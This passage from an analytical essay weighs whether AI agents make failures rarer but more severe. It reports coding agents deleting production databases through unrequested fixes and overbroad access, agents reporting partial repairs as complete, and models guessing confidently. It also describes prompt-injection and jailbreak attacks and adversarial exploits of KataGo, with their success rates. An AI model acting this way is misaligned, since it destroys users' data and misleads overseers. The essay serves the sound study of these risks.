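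*SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing Hochstein's scenario. It injected about sixty overlapping faults into a running application over an hour, with around six active at any time, and started an AI agent every two minutes. It then compared how much trouble users had in this run with how much they had in a run where nobody intervened.

| | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
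|---|---|---|
| AI methods that left users worse off than no action | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Worst result, compared with no action | 50% more disruption | 1% more |
| Best result, compared with no action | 13% less disruption | 23% less |

With the Kimi model, intervening often did more harm than leaving the system alone, while GPT-5.6 Luna mostly helped. A set of fixed rules without AI made things 11% worse, so harmful repairs are not unique to language models. No AI method repaired more than 2.3% of faults while they were still active, and the fixed rules repaired 2.4%.

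These results are too noisy to settle the argument. Each one averages only three runs, and the method with the best result in the table completed no confirmed repairs, so part of the variation may be chance. Tian and colleagues also chose an unusually harsh schedule, in which each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and spent less than eight dollars on each run. Stronger models might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's repairs can leave users worse off than doing nothing, the part of Hochstein's prediction that a sceptic might have dismissed as speculation.

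One partial remedy is to make repairs reversible. In *SREGym*, Clark and colleagues credit the success of the agent with the highest repair rate to its ability to undo a failed attempt before trying another. If an agent restores the system before it calls for help, people have only the original fault to fix.

Another approach is to let the agent investigate freely but restrict what it can change. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's own system for testing and releasing code fails. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes are most often code changes that the on-call engineer reviews and deploys. The article promotes a product and gives no success rate, so it is evidence of how one company divides the work but not of how well the agent does it.

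### A thousand exceptions

A hypothetical example helps show how much an agent's own mistakes matter. Suppose practised humans would fail on 50 of 1,000 exceptions. A company puts an agent in charge instead, and it resolves 980, escalates 15 to a human who is now out of practice, and mishandles five without anyone noticing.

| With the agent in charge | Exceptions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent resolves the problem | 980 | 0 |
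| Agent escalates to a human out of practice | 15 | 6 |
| Agent botches the repair unnoticed | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11 |

Failures fall from 50 to 11. The agent does more harm overall only if its average failure is more than about 4.5 times as harmful as the average old one (50 ÷ 11). Below that, the company has at least partly escaped automation's pattern.

The human in this example fails on 40% of the cases they receive, compared with 5% before. Some of this increase comes from selection rather than lost skill, because the agent passes on the cases it finds hardest, and practised humans might have failed on several of them too. Even if the whole increase came from lost practice, handovers would account for only six failures, compared with 50 under the old arrangement.

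If the six failed handovers each do only as much harm as an ordinary failure did before, the five botched repairs can each be up to 8.8 times as harmful before the company is worse off, since (50 − 6) ÷ 5 = 8.8. If the agent learned to escalate those five as well, and the human still failed on 40% of handovers, total failures would drop to eight. The average failure could then be about 6.3 times as harmful as before, up from 4.5, without leaving the company worse off. In this example, more handovers would make the system safer, even with a human who is out of practice.

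The example generously assumes that the agent resolves 98% of exceptions. A rougher estimate uses the 64.3% pass rate on *Incident-Arena*. Suppose the agent fixes all 950 easy exceptions, and the other 50 are as hard as the benchmark's tasks. The agent then fails on about 18, and if it reports all 18 as solved, the threshold falls to about 2.8. The agent still has fewer failures, but a much smaller increase in their severity would cancel that advantage.

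Averages also hide the fact that a single disaster can cancel the gain. If ten of the original eleven failures do ordinary harm, the eleventh has to be more than 40 times as harmful to offset everything the agent saved. That would be extraordinary for most software faults, but losing a company's main database could easily do that much harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

That is roughly what happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database (the live one its customers depended on) and its backups. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the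 records of people who had come to collect their cars.

This account comes from the founder, Jer Crane. He wrote that the company had contacted legal counsel, so he had a stake in how others divided the blame. Still, he attributed the deletion to an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, rather than to the agent alone.

According to Techzine, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It improvised a fix that nobody had asked for. It used an access token intended for a limited purpose and deleted a storage volume without checking what the deletion would affect.

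The agent's behaviour led to the failure, but most of its severity came from the infrastructure. The token gave far broader powers than its purpose required, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the most recent restore point was months old. With separate backups, the same mistake might have taken an afternoon to fix.

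Even with the blame divided this way, the case is awkward for the handover argument. The credential problem was the sort of exception that a capable agent is supposed to handle itself, but handing it over would have been the safe option. Work in a staging environment can wait, so the agent could have stopped, left a question for Crane and lost almost nothing. Handovers are dangerous in a cockpit because the aircraft keeps flying while the crew work out what is wrong. Much office and programming work has no such deadline, so an agent that resolves every exception itself removes little danger there.

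The agent later produced a statement admitting that it had acted on unverified assumptions. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can generate a plausible confession after almost any accident. Experiments give better evidence of whether the behaviour is common. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on operations tasks with vague instructions, which might not specify what to change or how far the change should reach. According to Fu and colleagues, who summarise the results, the agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The rate in everyday use may differ because the instructions were deliberately vague, but the PocketOS agent's behaviour does not look like a rare exception.

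A similar accident happened in July with a newer model. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 wiped a website's live database while the site's developer was having some pages reworked. The agent ran a command that needs a disposable database and gave it the address of the live one. The command emptied all 22 tables.

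The report rests on one developer's Reddit post about a personal project, so it is much weaker evidence than the PocketOS case. It also describes a milder outcome, in which the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, and he recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. As at PocketOS, the agent had direct access to live data and could run destructive commands without anyone's approval.

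### A human made almost the same mistake

People also delete databases by mistake. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair the copying of data between two database servers. According to the company's public postmortem, he meant to empty the directory on the secondary server but ran the command on the primary. He noticed within a second or two, but the command had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

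GitLab then found that its regular backups had been failing unnoticed. It recovered most of the data only because the same engineer had made a copy about six hours earlier for another purpose. It still lost the changes made in those six hours, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

The GitLab incident closely resembles the one at PocketOS. In both, a person or agent fixing a smaller problem confused two environments, or failed to check which one it was changing, and could destroy live data with one command. The GitLab engineer was practised and alert to the problem in front of him, but this did not prevent the data loss. His attempted repair made the original fault far worse, which is what Hochstein fears from agents. GitLab lost six hours of data and PocketOS lost months of it because PocketOS's surviving copy was older, so the difference is not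 evidence of whether humans or agents make worse mistakes.

Two anecdotes can show that agents and engineers are capable of the same disaster, but not how often each causes one. They therefore don't establish that agents are no riskier than engineers. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark, DBA-Bench, that comes closer to comparing those rates. On live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method 17.9%, far below the 98% of exceptions that the hypothetical agent resolves. For database repairs of this kind, a company that replaced its administrators with such a method would get more failures, whether or not they were more severe.

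## Silent failures: confidence, warning and detection

When the agents in *Incident-Arena* repaired only part of a fault, they nearly always declared the job complete, so their users would have had no reason to look for the rest. This is a silent failure, one that gives no sign when it happens, whereas an announced failure comes with a warning such as an alarm, an error message or a refusal to continue.

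Silence tends to make failures more severe because many kinds of harm accumulate until someone notices. For a fault that does damage at a steady rate,

harm per failure = initial damage + damage per hour × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a shop's software starts charging the wrong sales tax, which costs the shop $200 an hour. If an alarm goes off and staff fix the fault in half an hour, the shop loses $100. If an accountant discovers it 30 days later, the loss is $144,000. For faults like this, a machine that fails one-twentieth as often as people still does more harm overall if each failure lasts more than twenty times as long.

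Not all harm builds up this way. Deleting a database does most of its damage within seconds, and an alarm afterwards helps only if a copy survives. A wrong answer that nobody uses does no harm, however long it goes unnoticed. Unnoticed errors do the most harm when people build on them, for example when a wrong figure in a forecast ends up in a budget and then in contracts.

### The argument that AI makes failures quieter

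Someone who expects AI to worsen automation's pattern can argue as follows:

1. Older automated systems often stopped or raised an alarm when they reached their limits.
2. A language model in the same position produces a plausible answer instead.
3. People cannot reliably tell those answers from correct ones.

If so, AI turns announced failures into silent ones, and the average failure becomes more harmful even if there are fewer of them.

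Older systems do not always give warning when they fail. GitLab's backups failed for some time before anyone noticed, and Bainbridge's controller hid a developing fault from its operator. Still, engineers can attach an alarm to a pressure gauge because they know which readings are dangerous. An alarm for false sentences is much harder to build, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

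According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), users easily catch obvious mistakes but miss those in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. The article also cites research in which AI note-taking tools helped in medical settings, but only when professionals reviewed the notes. This suggests that some reviewers catch enough errors to make the tools worthwhile, so the claim that "people cannot reliably tell" may be too broad for experts working in their own field.

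### What happened as models stopped avoiding questions

The best-known evidence for this argument is now mostly of historical interest. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

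The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and carried out office tasks such as reformatting data. The team asked every question in 15 wordings and used simple programs to sort about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, hedges and text that did not answer the question. The researchers also surveyed people about how hard the questions looked, to compare the models' errors with human expectations.

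Later and larger models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many that earlier or smaller models would have avoided. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. It also rose little as questions got harder, which is when a user would most want a model to avoid answering.

This can produce the rare-but-severe pattern. Suppose, for example, that an avoided question costs the user one dollar in lost time and a wrong answer costs ten.

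| Per 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
| Avoided | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | 10 | 25 |
| All failures | 60 | 30 |
| Total cost of failures | 150 dollars | 255 dollars |
| Average cost of a failure | 2.50 dollars | 8.50 dollars |

The newer model fails half as often, but its failures cost more in total. The table leaves out the value of the 30 extra correct answers, which could easily outweigh the added cost. An accuracy score would show only the improvement from 40 to 70.

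The models also made errors on questions that seemed too easy to get wrong, where people have little reason to check the answer. No LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers and starts to treat it as a calculator, but the model then gets 3913 plus 92 wrong.

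In a second survey, participants judged whether the models' responses were correct, and could also choose "unsure". They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were hard. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check and participants rarely accepted wrong ones. Futurism reports that participants misjudged responses 10% to 40% of the time, though that figure seems to cover every kind of misjudgement, not only accepting wrong answers.

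This supports the argument less than it first appears to, because the early models gave little warning. Much of their avoidance was text that didn't answer the question, which a user could recognise as a failure even though the model didn't flag it. When the later models avoided a question, they were more likely to say they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, but say it was too inconsistent to make up for the general fall in avoidance.

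Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collects several other objections. Pablo Haya, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that the journal received the article in June 2023, so the models were old by the time it appeared. He tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering, and saw a significant improvement. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long additions, which are especially hard for them. His colleague Josep Curto noted that the participants were not experts, a limitation also stated in the paper.

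The team answered the complaint about old models in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, claiming that the same problems persist in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither this brief claim nor Haya's informal test is conclusive, and both concern models that developers have long since replaced.

Research on later models is mixed. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge, so a user could guess where to be careful, which was much harder with 2023 models. However, different models often chose the same wrong answer on the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not always expose the error.

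*Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment and found that several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on other runs. Users can usually tell when a tool hasn't finished, so these seem more like failures that users notice than silent ones. The shift towards silent failures is therefore not universal.

The evidence on summaries is less encouraging. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, chatbots drew broader conclusions than the articles they summarised, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse than older models. Asking for accuracy seemed to make this worse. An exaggerated summary is particularly hard to notice because the reader would have to read the original article, which most people ask for a summary to avoid. The models tested are no longer current. Newer models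 clearly make fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they give any warning of the ones they still make.

### Why a model would rather guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the missing warnings. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. They argue that a hallucination, a plausible but false statement, begins as an ordinary statistical error. If a model cannot learn from its training data to tell a false statement from a true one, it will sometimes produce the false one.

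That explains why models make false statements, but not why they fail to add that they are unsure. The paper attributes this failure to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. On the other 300, the first guesses and is right a fifth of the time, while the second responds "I don't know." With one point per correct answer, the first scores 760 and the second 700, so the first ranks higher despite giving 240 false answers. If the scoring also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first would drop to 520 and rank below the second.

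In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and p is the model's chance of being right, guessing pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves a model's expected score. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points raises that threshold to 90%. Developers could choose a penalty that matches how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored, because adding new hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

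Benchmarks may not be the only cause of overconfident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences, since people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. If so, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive for models to sound confident.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. This would mean that developers can manage the problem but never eliminate it. But AI need not be perfect to escape automation's pattern, and the proof does not show how many failures will remain or how much harm they will do.

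The account based on incentives is more hopeful, because people can change incentives. But it is an argument about what training rewards, and it does not establish how much easier or harder failures would be to notice if the scoring changed.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that reports its confidence could warn users of failures that would otherwise be silent. For that to work, the reports need both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual share of correct results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates correct results from wrong ones.

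A model can be perfectly calibrated without flagging any of its errors. This happens if it assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, because its confidence is then the same for right and wrong answers.

A second model is also right on 900 of 1,000 questions. It claims 99% confidence on 800 questions and gets 792 right, and it claims 54% on the other 200 and gets 108 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports are much more useful to a reviewer who has time to check 200 answers, because the 200 low-confidence answers contain 92 of its 100 errors.

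| | Always says 90% | Says 99% or 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 answers | 100 | 100 |
| Errors found by checking the 200 least confident answers | about 20 | 92 |
| Errors that remain | about 80 | 8 |
| Discrimination score | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For the first model, the reviewer has to choose the 200 answers at random. The discrimination score in the last row is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

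Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in the agents whose robustness they tested, by asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks, but on GAIA's open-ended tasks it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

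Better calibration may therefore not mean that a model has become better at identifying its wrong answers. A model that always reports 90% confidence is overconfident if it is right only 60% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 90%, it becomes perfectly calibrated, even though it still reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. The Princeton results do not show how much of the improvement came about this way, but it is a serious possibility because discrimination did not improve on GAIA.

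The measurements also depend on an accurate answer key. When a benchmark marks a correct result as wrong, a rightly confident agent looks overconfident. Calibration improved markedly when the team left out the faulty τ-bench tasks. Some of the overconfidence reported on other benchmarks may come from similar errors in those benchmarks.

Weak discrimination matters more when an agent acts on its own output than when a person does. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Discrimination matters most for Tane's plan for agents on call, because if an agent is equally confident about the faults it has fixed and the ones it has made worse, its confidence can't be used to decide when to page an engineer.

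### Whether models can learn to raise the alarm

A thermostat with a faulty sensor will keep heating the room because it has no way to check its own reading. Defenders of AI can argue that language models differ because developers can train them to abstain, check their work and report uncertainty. If this training works, general-purpose AI could flag failures that would have gone unnoticed in traditional machines.

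Some evidence suggests that models have the information needed to warn of likely errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Zhou and colleagues, whose results critics of AI often cite, don't regard the problem as permanent. They suggest giving models used in critical fields such as medicine the option to decline to answer, or pairing them with a separate AI supervisor.

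But a model that declines too often is not much use. Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 tasks and flags 90% of its errors, but also 5% of its correct results. Over 100,000 tasks, it makes 100 errors and flags 90 of them, along with 4,995 correct results. A reviewer would face about 55 false alarms for every real one and might well stop reading the warnings. If the model became ten times more accurate but flagged errors and correct results at the same rates, there would be about 555 false alarms for every real one. Useful warnings therefore become harder to produce as failures become rarer, as optimists expect them to.

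Unlike chatbots, agents can often test whether an action worked, but they do not always do so. The agents in *Incident-Arena* that reported partial repairs as complete could have kept checking the service. Some silent failures therefore seem to result from insufficient checking rather than a lack of knowledge, and developers can probably train agents to check more thoroughly more easily than they can fill gaps in knowledge.

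However, the benchmark's own tests caught these failures automatically, and a company can also check an agent's work without relying on the agent's reports. For example, an ordinary monitor that keeps measuring whether customers can log in will expose some false claims of success. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a more ambitious check from Amazon's cloud division. It looks for rare bugs in open-source programs by combining AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish facts about software. Amazon claims that it catches bugs that the most advanced models miss. Independent tests would be welcome, but the approach is sensible because a logical check is just as strict when the code looks convincing.

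Such checks need something definite to test, like whether a login page works. No monitor can detect whether a legal memo has overlooked an important case or a summary has exaggerated a finding. Silent failures are likely to last longest in that kind of work, where a person has to judge the result.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Software companies have many monitoring tools, but silent errors still reach their customers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. How far AI was responsible is disputed.

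The most detailed figures come from internal documents that *Business Insider* obtained and other outlets relayed. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. According to NDTV, this led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was partly responsible. On 5 March a second outage cost 6.3 million orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* adds that US orders fell by 99%. The documents attributed that outage to a change that someone had deployed without the formal approval process, and the reports do not link it to AI. (Press accounts disagree about which of the two outages lasted six hours.)

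The *Financial Times* also saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that the briefing note described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning their effects spread widely.

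Amazon rejects much of this. It said in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting one user's error spread further than it should have.

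Amazon's claim that the cause had nothing to do with AI is hard to accept, because the error began with an AI tool's bad advice, although a colleague who remembered the old wiki page could have given the same advice. Amazon is more persuasive about severity. As at PocketOS, a mistake involving AI set off the incident, but the surrounding systems largely determined how much damage it did.

Still, the incident shows how an AI tool can make an old problem harder to notice. An engineer who opens an outdated page may notice the date at the top or a reference to a system that no longer exists. A tool that turns the page into a direct answer can remove those clues. The advice then looks as trustworthy as if it came from a current page, and the engineer doesn't learn it was wrong until customers start to see errors.

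The larger outage counts against the idea that failures are severe mainly because they are silent. A 99% fall in orders would have been hard to miss, yet that outage led to more than fifty times as many lost orders as the one linked to Q. An alarm limits harm only if people can act on it quickly, and some failures do severe damage in the hours it takes to fix them.

Amazon's response is also disputed. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review each change. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both statements could be true if the reviews apply to every change, whether or not AI was involved.

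Amazon had made a similar defence of its cloud business after an incident in December 2025. The Indian Express reports that engineers had used Kiro, another Amazon AI coding tool, which chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a cost calculator for customers went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change.

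None of this shows whether AI has made Amazon's changes more or less likely to fail. NDTV notes that engineers using AI have been shipping more code, so incidents could become more common even if each change were safer than before. To find out, Amazon would have to compare incidents per change with and without AI, and record when an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. Without such a record, a log may show only the command the engineer typed, and an error that began with the tool will look like an ordinary human mistake.

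## Adversarial inputs: when someone looks for the rare failure

Amazon's outages came from mistakes in ordinary work, and the past frequency of such mistakes is a fair guide to how often they will happen again. But past frequency predicts failures poorly when someone wants the system to fail and can choose its inputs.

Suppose one input in a million triggers a certain fault. In a million ordinary uses, the fault appears about once. Its rarity makes the input harder for an attacker to find, but an attacker who has found it can send it a thousand times and cause a thousand failures.

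A system therefore has two different tails of rare failures. The ordinary tail consists of the failures that unusual inputs cause when they turn up by chance. The adversarial tail consists of the failures that someone can find with a given amount of effort. Tests on randomly chosen tasks measure the first and may reveal almost nothing about the second. If a is the share of uses that come from attackers, p the failure rate in ordinary use and s the success rate of an attack, then

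failures per use = (1 − a) × p + a × s

Suppose that, in addition to the one-in-a-million fault discussed earlier, one use in 10,000 is an attack that works half the time. A million uses then produce about one failure from ordinary use and 50 from attacks. Making the model ten times more reliable in ordinary use would lower the total only from about 51 to about 50.

Attackers also raise the average severity of failures, because they look for the faults most useful to them. An assistant that misreads an email by accident will usually just write an odd reply, but an attacker will look for an email that makes it forward a confidential file or do whatever else its permissions allow.

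### The argument that AI is easier to attack

Someone who expects AI to worsen automation's pattern can argue as follows:

1. A general-purpose model accepts open-ended language from many sources, including strangers.
2. Nobody can list or test all its possible inputs.
3. An agent acts on what it reads.
4. So people can search for its rare faults and trigger them again and again.

If this is right, a falling failure rate in ordinary use could hide a growing exposure to attack.

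The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same form, and it may follow both. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a real vulnerability of this kind, EchoLeak. Before Microsoft fixed it, a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. According to the survey, an injection may make a chatbot write something misleading, but it can make an agent run code or take an irreversible action, which is why the third premise matters.

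Older automation has far fewer inputs. A plant controller reads a set of gauges and takes settings from its operators, so an attacker first has to reach the equipment. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, still got into the controllers of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and changed their speed while the operators saw normal readings. The main difference is how much effort an attack takes. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery, whereas someone attacking an email assistant may need little more than an email address.

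The effort needed to find dangerous inputs is also the weak point of the argument. The second premise is true, but it does not imply that anyone can find these inputs easily. They might be so scarce that nobody ever finds them. An optimist could add that a sufficiently capable system will have few of them. Researchers have tested this claim on a game that computers play much better than people.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

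In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. The opponent could check how KataGo's neural network evaluated any position but could not see inside the network, and it could make only legal moves.

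The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which the team estimates already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Amateurs can beat the opponent, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This was also a silent failure, because KataGo typically put its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often did not fall until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it, without help from a computer, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

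Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited this weakness. A deliberate search found a way to trigger it in nearly every game.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original opponent then won almost no games. But after more training against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

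Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The team trained new attackers against each defended program.

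| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo without a defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search generally helps the defender, so only rows with the same number of steps are comparable. At 4,096 steps, training on attack positions cut the attacker's win rate from 97% to 65%. The nine rounds also made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the resulting program in 81% of games at 512 steps but in 4% at 4,096. The defended programs did well against the attacks they had trained against, but none withstood all the new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring,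 which even a novice can learn to avoid.

It should have been easy to build a robust system for Go, because KataGo far surpasses people, its opponents can make only legal moves, and it learned by playing against an opponent. The results are therefore strong evidence that even very high average skill does not remove weaknesses that an attacker can find with moderate resources. They also suggest that the first premise of the worsening argument is less important than it looks, because the attacks succeeded without open-ended language. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a Go program may be unusually easy to exploit, and these attackers could practise for as long as they liked.

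### How often hidden instructions work on agents

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one model trained to resist injections, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.

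People did even better than the automated attackers. In a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while a group drawn from over 500 human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how much effort it took to break each defence, so the results show only that the defences can fail.

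A public competition gives a better idea of how often an attempt succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

Success rates ranged from 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These figures probably overstate the chance that a single real attack would succeed, because contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Despite the low rates, contestants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

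The organisers also reran a selection of successful attacks. Against the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, these attacks worked again at least half the time. A successful attack does not necessarily work every time, because language models do not always respond to the same input in the same way. But for Opus 4.5, an attack that has worked once is about a hundred times as likely to succeed as a typical attempt (at least 50%, compared with 0.5%).

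More capable models were not reliably more robust. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Attack success differed widely among models with similar scores, which suggests that robustness depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. The selected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the rate was below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this improvement is against a fixed set of attacks, and the defended Go programs also learned to resist the fixed set they faced.

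Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents shared notes and tried up to 320 times to get a target model to take an action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the results when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model.

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
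|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The trend within Google's models is clearly downward, but the last drop is not due only to time, because Argon is a flagship and the others belong to the lighter Flash line. The three models at the bottom, which anyone can download, had almost no resistance to the attacks.

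Two features of the experiment make these rates higher than they would be in practice. The actions were harmless, so a model was less likely to treat them as an attack, and the team had switched off the defences that Google places around its models. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. That attacker had 25 attempts per scenario and pursued harmful goals, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the defences.

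Neither the competition nor the Google experiment measured how people would do in the agent's place. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and an agent that fell for fewer of them would be an improvement even if a determined attacker could still fool it.

### Many attempts at a low rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

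1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8 | 26 |
| 0.5% | about 140 | about 460 |
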